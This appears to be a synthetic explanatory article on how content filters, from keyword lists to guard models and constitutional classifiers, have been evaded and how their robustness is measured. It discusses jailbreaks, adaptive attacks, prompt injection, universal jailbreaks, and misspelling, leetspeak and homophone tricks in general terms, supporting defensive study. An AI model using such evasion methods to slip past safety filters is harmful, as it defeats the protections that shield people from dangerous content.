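# How easily content filters have been evaded, from keyword lists to constitutional classifiers

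## How content filters work and how their resistance to evasion is measured

A content filter decides whether to allow, flag or block a piece of text. Internet forums and online games have long used filters to keep obscenities out of posts and user names. Social media companies run them on comments, and AI companies run them on users' questions to chatbots and the chatbots' answers. People have evaded filters for almost as long as filters have existed, by misspelling banned words, agreeing on codes for them or, with chatbots, wrapping forbidden requests in other text. The four generations of filters are keyword lists, toxicity classifiers, guard models and constitutional classifiers. The newer ones learn from examples instead of matching words, and the older ones are still used alongside them.

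### Four generations of filter

A keyword list filter searches text for listed words or patterns. When it finds a match, it deletes the word, overwrites it or rejects the whole message. More elaborate lists use patterns that cover several spellings of a word, or make exceptions so that a short word triggers the filter only when it stands alone. The operator of the forum or game usually maintains the list. The filter matches characters without regard to meaning, which is why AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts in April 1996. The town's name contains an obscene word.

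A toxicity classifier replaces the keyword list with a statistical model trained on comments that people labelled as abusive or harmless. The best known is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, opened to outside developers in 2017. It takes a short text, without the conversation around it, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to drive someone out of a discussion. It scores insults, threats, profanity and a few other attributes separately. At its peak, Perspective processed 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Publishers including the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems. The service stays active until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset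 Announcement and Transition Period*.

Guard models, which arrived with chatbots, are separate language models that label a chatbot's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *Defensive M2S* (2026) credits Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, with pioneering the fine-tuning of a language model (training it further on a narrow task) to check both a chatbot's inputs and its outputs. Llama Guard used six categories of risk. Its successor, according to *ExpGuard* (2026), returns "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category that applies. Google, Nvidia, IBM and Alibaba have also built guard models. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of such systems, includes some that let the operator supply the categories and one that also checks the reasoning that certain AI models write out before they answer.

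A guard model is a language model, so its output is a prediction of the next word. *DARWIN* (2026), a study of jailbreaks and guard models, describes how to turn these predictions into decisions. Google's ShieldGemma compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word and treats the text as unsafe if "Yes" is more likely. Most other guard models write out a label, which ordinary software then extracts from the text. ShieldGemma's method gives the operator a number to adjust, which a written label does not provide.

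Constitutional classifiers are guard models that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trains on synthetic examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers first write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about forbidden and permitted content. The chemical-weapons version, for example, forbids acquiring restricted chemicals but permits explaining high-school chemistry. A language model with no training in refusal then writes prompts and answers across all the categories. The developers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks. They then fine-tune language models on the examples and a large pool of harmless text.

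The 2025 system used two such classifiers. One checked the prompt. The other read the answer as the protected model wrote it, and after every token (a word or part of a word) estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a set level, the answer stopped. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the answer together with its prompt, because an answer in disguised terms can look harmless on its own.

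### Thresholds and false alarms

A filter that scores text blocks it when the score passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. The Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for comment sections that uses Perspective, rejects comments that score above 0.8 by default. If a site's owner lowers the threshold to 0.6, the filter also rejects comments that score between 0.6 and 0.8, some of them abusive and some harmless. Lowering a threshold can therefore raise both the share of harmful text that the filter catches and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly blocks, and cannot reduce either.

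The scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap, so any threshold will block some harmless texts, miss some harmful ones, or both. For example, a victim who quotes an insult in order to report it uses the same words as the person who wrote it. A better filter has less overlap, and a fair way to compare two filters is to set them to the same false-positive rate and measure which catches more harmful texts. A claim that a filter "blocks 95% of attacks" means little without its false-positive rate.

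Sources disagree about what a Perspective score of 0.8 means. A question posted on GitHub quotes Perspective's documentation as saying that 8 out of 10 people would find such a comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half harmless, and they argue that the resulting number doesn't reflect how common abuse is, how severe a comment is, or how far human labellers agree. Google Cloud's *Moderating text*, the guide to another scoring service, similarly warns that a sentence about a robot punching someone may get a higher probability of being unsafe than one about a robot slashing someone, though many would call the slashing worse. The guide leaves customers to test which blocking level suits them.

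Anthropic's researchers first decide how many false positives they will accept, then set their filters' thresholds accordingly. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts while raising the false-positive rate by no more than 5% on single questions and 0.5% on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. Both groups had reason to be strict, because an early prototype with thresholds set for robustness refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

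A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds negligible. Whether it is depends on how rare harmful text is, and an example with invented round numbers shows why. A service handles 10 million messages a day, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful messages and 9,999,000 harmless ones. The filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 900 harmful messages and 9,999 harmless ones. Only 900 of the 10,899 flags are correct, about 8%. In general, if *h* is the share of messages that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then

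share of flags that are correct = *ch* / (*ch* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

When 1 message in 100 is harmful, about 90% of the same invented filter's flags are correct. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless text, 99.9% are correct. Only the share of harmful messages differs between the three cases. A developer who measures the filter only on a balanced set will therefore greatly overestimate how many of its flags will be correct in real traffic, where harmful messages are rarer.

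Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful messages through. If a higher threshold cut the hypothetical false-positive rate to 0.01% and the detection rate to 60%, 600 of 1,600 flags would be correct (37.5%), but 400 harmful messages a day would get through instead of 100. This tradeoff is less severe if a flag triggers a second check instead of a refusal. In a version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a classifier that used little compute screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate one, and only the second could refuse. The first classifier could have a low threshold because its false alarms only used some extra computing time.

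### Evading a platform and evading an AI model

Text written to evade a platform's filter must still make sense to its human audience, preferably a large one. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, treat this as a trade-off: as the disguise gets heavier, fewer filters detect the meaning, but fewer readers recover it. They disguised each of twenty false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways at five strengths, then had seven language models try to flag the results as misinformation and, separately, to restore the original words.

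For one of those models, GPT-4o-mini, it took an average of 2.7 code words in a sentence before half the statements escaped detection, but a single unfamiliar code word cut correct reconstruction to 40%. The model could restore most altered spellings, and it still flagged over 80% of the statements at the strongest setting of one such disguise. In this test, then, the disguises that evaded the filter also made the statements hard to understand. But the readers were language models with no prior knowledge of the code. A community that shares a vocabulary can follow a much heavier disguise, as Fillies and colleagues expect, so a test with human readers might show a different balance between evasion and readability.

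A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a protected model to give an answer that its safeguards are meant to block. To be useful, the prompt must pass the filter, the model must still understand the request, and the answer must be correct. Often the answer must pass a filter too. But the answer needs only one reader, so the attacker can accept an ugly format that a social media audience would not tolerate.

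In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the term "jailbreak tax" for the loss of quality in a model's answers after a jailbreak. Answers about weapons are hard to grade, so they trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, where the right answers are known, and then ran eight published jailbreaks against them. Every jailbreak got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Cunningham and colleagues found a milder loss when they tested two disguised attacks on Claude Opus 4. Its score on a set of hard science questions dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The tax is not a dependable protection because it shrinks as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found an average loss of 33.1% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and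 7.7% for the much more capable Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

### Fixed tests, adaptive attackers and the cost of getting through

The simplest measure of robustness is the attack success rate on a fixed set of attempts, which is the share that gets past the filter. The test takes few resources, anyone can repeat it, and it can compare two filters on the same attempts, but it includes only attacks that someone thought of before the test began.

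An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, so a filter that scores well on a fixed set of attempts can still fail. If a filter stops 99% of the attempts in a fixed set, and each of an attacker's attempts has the same 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. The fixed-set figure is an average over attempts, but the attacker needs only one to succeed. Real attempts are not independent, which helps the attacker, who sees which variants the filter blocked and drops them. Developers can also unintentionally overstate their filter's performance by testing it on the kinds of attack they trained it on. To avoid this, Sharma and colleagues held out 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. These attempts were still fixed, so they did not change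 in response to the filter.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that defences which looked robust on a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers optimised against them, so it tests with an adversary who knows the defence. A similar gap appears in tests of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences with the best scores on 420 fixed cases let through up to 50% of attacks that adapted to them. Some of that gap is probably due to selection, since cost limited the adaptive test to 40 cases chosen as vulnerable. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports results for both fixed and adaptive attacks. With the classifiers, 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written attempts succeeded, compared with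 86% without them. In a week-long public trial, one participant found a single strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. Such jailbreaks matter because a dangerous project takes many steps, and a novice cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. If an attacker got a usable answer to each step 60% of the time, and the steps were independent, ten in a row would succeed about 0.6% of the time. Retries would improve those odds, but a universal jailbreak would largely remove the problem by working reliably on nearly every step.

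Each test defines a "universal" jailbreak differently, and the definition can decide the result. Sharma and colleagues asked for answers to ten questions and scored them at two levels, half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer and roughly as detailed. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and added a lesser category, "high-risk vulnerability", for any attack that answered more than five of them at the half-detail level. A test can therefore find no universal jailbreak but still find a fair number of serious partial successes.

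A determined attacker may eventually get through any filter, so testers increasingly measure how much effort that takes. They do this by red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to defeat a system in order to measure and improve it. The UK's AI Security Institute starts its model safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, from an estimate of the effort a malicious user would need. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly 40-fold, though every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way. The time also depends on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

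The number of hours it takes to break a filter depends on who is attacking and with what tools. Sharma and colleagues estimated their hours from usage logs and corrected them with participants' own reports, which they acknowledge may run high. Cunningham and colleagues avoid self-reporting by giving the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, but an attacker with an automated tool can send thousands of queries for very little money. Resistance can also be measured in money. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but an unclaimed prize shows only that no participant found one for that sum in the time allowed. Test conditions also affect the results. In Anthropic's public trial, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers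 unchanged for the whole week, whereas a company defending a live product could have patched them.

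## Three views on whether learned filters are harder to evade

Researchers who build content filters and researchers who break them agree on many of the measurements but draw different conclusions from them. Some hold that learning from examples made filters much harder to evade than keyword lists. Others hold that every filter can be evaded once a capable attacker studies it, however well it scored on a fixed test. A third group credits much of the protection to measures outside the classifier, such as watching accounts, banning users and forbidding only a short list of subjects. The groups overlap. Nicholas Carlini co-authored two of the papers most sceptical of filters, and both list Anthropic as his employer. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* has evidence that each group can cite.

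### What learning adds

The general argument for expecting learned filters to do better comes from Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which does not mention filters. Sutton argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a great deal of computation beat methods built on researchers' own knowledge. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Computing power hardly changes during a single project, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. A few years later far more computation is available, and a simpler program that can use it overtakes the one with human knowledge built in.

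Sutton's main examples are games. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. He finds the same pattern in Go, about twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. He argues that built-in knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off, and it can even hold up further progress. Search and learning are the two methods he expects to keep improving as computation grows.

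A keyword list is almost entirely built-in knowledge, since each entry records something a moderator knows. If there are three ways to write each letter, a five-letter word has 243 spellings and a ten-letter word has 59,049. Patterns can cover many of these at once, but somebody still has to think of each pattern. If a learned filter has picked up what the variants have in common, nobody needs to list them, and more examples and computation should improve the filter without new rules. By Sutton's argument, keyword lists should do well early, level off and fall behind trained models, and large filters should do better than small ones.

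His argument applies less well to a contest in which both sides can compute. People change their spelling and phrasing to defeat a filter, while nobody changes the sounds of English to defeat a speech recogniser. Attackers can also use search and learning, and their computation gets cheaper at the same rate. The essay gives good reason to think that a learned filter will beat a keyword list against the same attacker, but none to think that filters will gain on attackers who have their own computers. It also suggests that automated attacks will eventually overtake handmade ones. That had not happened by late 2025, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, still found human experts more effective than their algorithms.

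Constitutional classifiers only partly follow Sutton's advice. He wanted researchers to build in methods for finding patterns rather than the patterns themselves. People write the rules for what to forbid, which somebody has to decide anyway, and the model learns from examples how to recognise it. But Anthropic's researchers also choose which known styles of attack to imitate in the training data, much as a moderator updates a keyword list.

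Anthropic's case for learned filters rests more on adaptability than on computation. Sharma and colleagues wanted a safeguard that stops universal jailbreaks, is cheap enough to run on a live product, and can change as new dangers and attacks appear. They use written rules to meet the last requirement. To forbid a new subject, the developers edit the rules, generate new examples and train again, without needing to collect real harmful conversations. The rules also describe what is permitted, so the training data includes harmless texts that resemble the forbidden ones. Anyone who reads the rules can also see what the filter should do, which is much harder to work out from thousands of labelled comments.

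Developers can adapt a learned filter to a new subject by changing its rules, as Sharma and colleagues showed when they moved from rules about several kinds of weapon to rules about chemical weapons alone. A new kind of disguise may need more than new rules. Cunningham and colleagues found two classes of attack that got past the 2025 design, both of which exploited the fact that each classifier saw only part of the conversation. The remedy was a single classifier that reads the prompt and answer together, and it needed no special training against these attacks. This supports the claim that developers can repair a learned filter, but here engineers who understood the attacks changed the design, and new rules would not have fixed the problem.

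Anthropic's researchers also combine several defenses, citing the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every layer of protection has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The layers here are a check on the prompt, a check on the answer and the protected model's own training to refuse. If each layer missed 10% of attacks, and the misses were independent, only 0.1% of attacks would pass all three.

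Nasr and colleagues object that an attacker looks for a text that passes all the layers, and they report that combining several detectors did not stop their attacks. Layers help to the extent that they fail on different texts, and Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence that layers can be built to do so. They trained a "linear probe", a classifier that needs very little compute and reads the protected model's internal activity instead of the text. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's judgements matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' judgements matched each other, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. The attempts came from earlier red-teaming, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to the combination.

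None of these researchers claims that evasion has become impossible. Cunningham and colleagues concede that no defence is perfectly robust and that adversaries typically find new ways around whatever worked before. Anthropic's announcement of the 2025 classifiers acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks may get through, but says that finding them takes "far more effort" than it would without the classifiers. Anthropic mainly wants to stop novices, so a filter succeeds if it makes evasion too difficult for them, even if an expert could still manage it.

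### Why an attacker who adapts has the advantage

A filter's threshold sets its decision boundary, the line between the texts it blocks and those it allows. Training places this boundary where the filter makes few errors on average over the training examples. An attacker needs only one text that carries the forbidden request and that the filter allows, and can keep searching until one turns up. The developer can retrain the filter to block that text, but the training examples will never cover more than a tiny fraction of what people could write.

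Nasr and colleagues therefore judge a defence by the strongest attacker who might face it. They borrow this standard from computer security, where the assumption that the attacker knows how the system works goes back to an 1883 work by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. They also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. A cipher can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, but a filter that a cluster of processors can defeat in a day has no such security. By this standard, one successful adaptive attack shows that a defence isn't robust, while a failed attack proves very little, because someone else may do better.

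Nasr and colleagues applied the standard to twelve published defences, including four detectors that work as filters, and broke them all, most with success rates above 90%. They did not test constitutional classifiers. They would still keep detectors as one part of a wider defence, because detectors are easy to deploy and stop careless or opportunistic attackers.

Their pessimism has precedent in research on image classifiers. For about a decade, researchers have known that tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Many have published defences, and others have regularly broken them with variations on simple, known attacks. Adding a separate detector did not help much, because an attacker could fool both it and the classifier. Training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed to protect against new ones. Searching for new attacks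 on the model throughout its training worked to a degree, but protected only against the kinds of attack included in the search. Anthropic's automated method, as Sharma and colleagues describe it, uses a language model to write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. This is broader than a fixed collection, but it seems closer to one than to a search for the current classifier's own weak points.

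Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that text is a harder problem than images. Image researchers agreed on a bound, such as a maximum change to each pixel. Within that bound they could search systematically for the worst case, train against it, and sometimes prove that no permitted change would alter the classifier's answer. Jailbreaks have no such bound, because an attacker may use any text of any length. "Harmful" also has no formal definition. Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a filter that resembles the judge can get a near-perfect score because the two miss the same texts.

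Rando and colleagues consider the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks. An image classifier has to recognise a cat in some pictures and reject it in others, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. They reply that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and that an attacker can break a harmful request into questions that look innocent separately. Another objection is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but think the field has barely improved the worst case. On their account, attack success rates can fall without any real gain in security.

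There is also reason to doubt that Sutton's argument, which is about performance, carries over to robustness. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), published the month before his essay, Carlini and another group of co-authors observe that even where machines are more accurate than people, an adversary can often reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing. They conclude that robustness is a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance". If this holds for filters, more computation will make them better at judging ordinary text but no harder to attack.

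Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger classifiers, and those trained on more data, caught more jailbreak attempts at a fixed false-positive rate. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Sharma and colleagues tested on attempts written in advance. A larger filter might catch many more of those and still have gaps that an adaptive attacker could find with about the same effort. The scaling result would be much stronger evidence that larger filters are harder to evade if the attackers had been able to adapt to each size of filter.

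### Robustness as cost and robustness as impossibility

Much of this disagreement is about the word "robust". Nasr and colleagues write that they want to know whether a defence is effective, and that how hard it is to break is a separate question, which they leave aside. Anthropic's researchers define robustness by that difficulty, so a filter works against a particular attacker if finding a working jailbreak takes more money, time and skill than that attacker has. Nasr and colleagues want a filter that no attacker has the resources to break, as with a good cipher.

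A filter can pass the first test and fail the second. The UK AI Security Institute now needs far longer to break the best-defended systems, but it still breaks them all. Its universal jailbreaks reliably extract forbidden information almost as accurate as a similar model gives without safeguards. Davies, who works on the institute's red team, calls the improvement real but thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it", because his team builds more sophisticated attacks whenever the defenders progress.

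*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, takes the cost definition literally. It starts from the claim that "every frontier AI model has a price to break" and estimates that price in dollars for an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit. The highest estimate among four leading models was more than a hundred times the lowest. This is more informative than knowing only that all filters can fail, because it shows governments and customers which ones are cheap to break.

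Estimates of what it takes to break a filter are only upper bounds, as Nasr and colleagues would point out. If a tester breaks a filter in 30 hours, someone of that skill needs at most 30 hours, and the estimate drops as soon as somebody finds a faster way. FAR.AI acknowledges that its headline prices assume a low-effort attacker, and that for some models expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty programme that paid for successful attacks, and for one version of their system, participants found no universal jailbreak that matched an unprotected model's detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

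Once someone finds a jailbreak, other people can use it too. If it costs $10,000 to find and yields 1,000 answers, each answer costs $10, and someone who copies it from a forum pays almost nothing. The UK institute needed only 10 minutes to break one system because the weakness was already public. A high discovery cost therefore protects against novices only if the discoverers keep the jailbreak secret or the developer fixes the weakness quickly.

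Averages over products have a similar problem. An attacker who gets nowhere with one chatbot can try another, and so only needs to break the least protected model that has the dangerous knowledge. This is FAR.AI's main warning.

Anthropic's researchers reply that a copied jailbreak may give poor answers and that developers can patch it. The UK institute noted in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that its automated attack, which got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, took months of research to develop, whereas constitutional classifiers are meant to resist less skilled people with smaller budgets. An attack that only a government laboratory can build therefore does not show that the classifiers fail against amateurs, though it does suggest what amateurs may be able to do later.

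Delay can be valuable in itself. The institute expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, so that every dangerous ability of today's leading models eventually appears in some unguarded model. Strong safeguards on the leading models postpone the moment when misuse becomes cheap and easy. The institute calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", which gives governments and companies time to prepare. For this argument to hold, *C* has to stay high for only a year or two, a much less demanding standard than a cipher has to meet.

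### Protection from outside the classifier

A company that runs a chatbot can see who is asking, how often, and what they asked before. It can use that information even when its classifier misjudges a message. People who stress this think that when a chatbot resists attack, the classifier often gets credit that belongs to the safeguards around it, though they do not necessarily think classifiers are weak.

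Account bans are the simplest example. An adaptive attacker learns from failed attempts, and a filter that only refuses lets the attacker keep trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, every failure raises a flag, and the company closes an account after ten flags. The attacker then uses up about 100 accounts, on average, for each success. The attack success rate is unchanged, but the attack is much harder to carry out. The UK institute ran its automated attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, and expects that repeated flags would have led to the closure of ordinary accounts. It recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, because better judgement of single messages may not stop attacks of this kind.

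A narrow list of forbidden subjects also helps. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for help with purifying a restricted chemical, so a filter for that subject can be strict and still refuse few legitimate requests. Violence, sex and crime come up constantly in novels, news and medical questions, so an equally strict filter for them would refuse too many. The institute gives this as one possible reason why it finds jailbreaks much more easily outside biological misuse. The other is that developers may have worked harder on biology. Davies reports that jailbreaks took hours for biology and minutes for other harmful content, but that comparison came from a single model.

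Sharma and colleagues, like Cunningham and colleagues, tested their filters against human attackers only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which makes it harder to credit learning in general. Neither group's results show that the same training would protect a broad subject such as fraud or harassment at a tolerable false-positive rate. Even with this narrow focus, false refusals rose, and Sharma and colleagues found the rise more noticeable on chemistry questions than in ordinary traffic.

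Anthropic's researchers have a better reply on bans and repairs. They made no repairs during their week-long public trial, so any resistance the classifiers showed then owed little to such measures. The company doesn't dispute their value. In its announcement, it mentions investigating users who repeatedly trigger a filter and recommends combining the classifiers with other defences.

Sceptics reply that outside measures make a system harder to study as well as harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that complex layered systems, and secrecy about how they work, have clearly protected users. But companies change their products without announcing it, and a researcher who sees an old attack fail cannot tell whether the filter has improved, the company has blocked that one text, or something else in the system has changed. They worry that these systems appear safer while researchers understand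 them less, and cite cases from other areas of security where keeping researchers out led to serious breaches.

All the protection discussed so far, including the constitutional classifier's, depends on the company keeping control of the computer that runs the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make the model run, so anyone can use a private copy. The user of such a copy can switch off a separate classifier, and there is no account to ban. According to the UK institute, basic techniques also remove the model's trained refusals cheaply, and the developer cannot patch weaknesses after release.

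### The factual questions that divide the views

Some of the disagreement is about definitions, which evidence can't settle, but the rest depends on facts that the historical record can at least partly supply.

1. Did learned filters close the old tricks? If altered spellings and coded words that beat keyword lists fail against toxicity classifiers and guard models, learning did generalise to variants that nobody listed. This is where Sutton's argument is on its firmest ground, since the attackers are ordinary people with little computation. If small changes to the old tricks still work, sceptics can say that learning moved the gaps without closing them.

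2. Did evasion become more expensive, and for whom? A fair comparison holds the attacker's skill, the subject, the false-positive rate and the definition of success constant. Few published comparisons manage all of that. The cost may also have risen for novices while falling for experts with automated tools, in which case both Anthropic's researchers and Nasr and colleagues would be right about the attackers they have in mind.

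3. If the cost rose, did scale raise it, or targeted work? The UK institute found little connection between how capable a model is and how well its safeguards hold, and attributes the differences mainly to the effort and money that companies spend on defence. FAR.AI likewise credits more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. Neither finding contradicts Sharma and colleagues, who enlarged the filter, while the institute compared the models that filters protect. A more capable protected model can even make matters worse, since it may follow a disguised request that a smaller filter cannot read. Filters have to be cheap to run, so they will usually be smaller than the models they guard. If most of the gain came from people studying particular attacks on particular subjects, the history of filters fits Sutton's lesson badly.

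4. What did the gain cost? The bill includes harmless text refused, computation spent on checking every message, and legitimate users investigated or banned. It also includes the subjects that developers left lightly guarded while they concentrated on weapons. Any filter can be made harder to evade by blocking more, so a rise in the attacker's costs is evidence of a better filter only if these other costs did not rise along with it.

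## How misspellings and coded words beat keyword lists

Most tricks for evading keyword lists change the characters that the filter compares but leave the meaning clear to a human reader.

### How a list matches text

The simplest list filter splits a message at spaces and punctuation and looks up each piece. If "ass" is on the list, the filter blocks that word but not "class". It misses plurals and spellings with one character changed unless the operator has listed them too. In Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, the spam-filter developer John Graham-Cumming gives "V1agra" and "V i a g r a" as spellings that most people can read but basic word-blocking software may not recognise.

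To catch plurals and compounds, the operator can set the filter to match listed words even inside longer words. A filter that blocks "ass" this way also blocks "class", "passenger" and "grass". This is called the Scunthorpe problem, after the English town whose residents AOL's filter stopped from creating accounts. Operators usually fix it with a list of exceptions, but they then have two lists to maintain and must keep adding surnames and place names to the second.

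A pattern can describe a family of spellings in one line, for example "an *a* or an @ sign, followed by two or more of *s* or $". Many filters also normalise a message before they search it. They convert it to lower case, strip accents, replace digits and symbols with the letters they resemble, delete punctuation inside words and shorten runs of repeated letters. This undoes much leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits, so that "leet" becomes "1337". Stewart and Eisenstein (2017), in *#thighgap to #thyghgapp*, class leetspeak as typographic variation, alongside spellings that follow the sound ("jus" for "just") and those that use a character for a syllable ("b4"). A table of digits and letters undoes only the typographic kind, and some digits are ambiguous, since 1 stands for *l* in "1337" and for *i* in "V1agra".

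Each of these conversions also makes different texts look the same. If the filter turns 5 into *s*, the A55, a main road in North Wales, becomes "ass". If it deletes spaces, "was saying" contains "ass". If it shortens double letters, "ass" becomes "as".

A looser method measures how close each word is to a listed one. Edit distance is the number of letters someone must insert, delete or change to turn one word into another. Sood, Antin and Churchill (2012), in *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection*, tried this and found that their filter flagged "shirt" and first names such as "Mike". They therefore exempted every word in an English dictionary and every common first name. The exemptions remove these false alarms but also let through any ordinary word used as a code.

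### Swearing and hashtags

Sood and her co-authors tested how well various kinds of matching detect profanity. They collected comments posted on a social news site in the spring of 2010 and paid online workers to mark whether each contained profanity, disguised or not. They kept the 6,354 comments on which at least two thirds of the workers agreed. About 9.4% were profane. They checked these comments against two profanity lists from the internet, one that forum operators share and a larger one that volunteers maintain. For comparison, they trained a statistical model on the labelled comments to learn which word stems and pairs of words tend to accompany profanity.

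| Filter | Profane comments caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Forum operators' list | 20% | 64% |
| Volunteers' list | 37% | 56% |
| Volunteers' list, also matching word stems | 40% | 53% |
| Volunteers' list, also matching near-misspellings | 42% | 55% |
| Trained model alone | 42% | 84% |
| Trained model, volunteers' list or near-misspellings (any one is enough) | 64% | 62% |

In 1,000 such comments, about 94 would be profane. The forum operators' list would find 19 of them and wrongly flag about 11 harmless comments. The volunteers' list would find 35 and wrongly flag 27. Every list classified about 90% or 91% of the comments correctly, but so would a filter that never flagged anything.

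Near-matching added only five percentage points to what the volunteers' list caught. Either the rule was too cautious or most of the swearing that the list missed wasn't a slight misspelling of a listed word. The trained model caught no more than the best list, but it raised far fewer false alarms, and combining the two caught many comments that each had missed alone. These were everyday comments, and someone trying to beat a list would presumably get past it more often than the average commenter. Small lists remain common in free software. Zhou's *Building a Better Profanity Detection Library with scikit-learn* found lists of 32, 140 and 418 words in three profanity filters for programmers.

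When Instagram banned hashtags that people used to encourage one another to starve, users moved to altered spellings of the same tags. A hashtag ban matches the whole tag, so each new spelling opens a new page that people can search for and follow. *Thyghgapp* (2016), by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech, examined the communities that formed around these variants. Posts in these communities mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than those of the wider eating-disorder community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016).

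This comparison can't establish the university's headline claim that banning words "makes it worse". The ban may have pushed vulnerable people into worse company. It may also have separated out those most committed to the subject, who had the most reason to learn the new spellings. The evidence that the ban failed to remove the material is much stronger. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), a later study of more than two million Instagram posts, found that altered spellings grew more frequent over time. Evasion was probably only part of the reason, because the study also notes that unusual spelling helps a community build solidarity and distinguish itself from outsiders.

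Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and adding links to help organisations on the results page, or having the search box suggest terms related to recovery. Both ideas depend on people still using the original word, which a ban discourages.

### Homophones on Weibo

Instagram's moderators could only ban a variant after people had started using it. Moderators could instead try to list every possible variant in advance, and research on the Chinese platform Sina Weibo gives an idea of how much work that would take. Weibo's users had long replaced censored words with homophones, words that sound the same or nearly the same. The best-known example is "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like "harmonise", a slang term for censorship. Chinese has many homophones because its thousands of characters share a few hundred syllables.

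Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, had software choose homophones partly at random, so that no single substitute became common enough to add to a keyword list. They took 608 posts that Weibo had previously censored and reposted each from new accounts, once as written and once with homophones replacing the sensitive words. Weibo let 576 of the disguised posts appear and 552 of the undisguised ones. After 48 hours, about 41% of the published posts in each group were gone, but the disguised posts that Weibo deleted had lasted 3.9 hours on average, compared with 1.3 hours for the undisguised ones.

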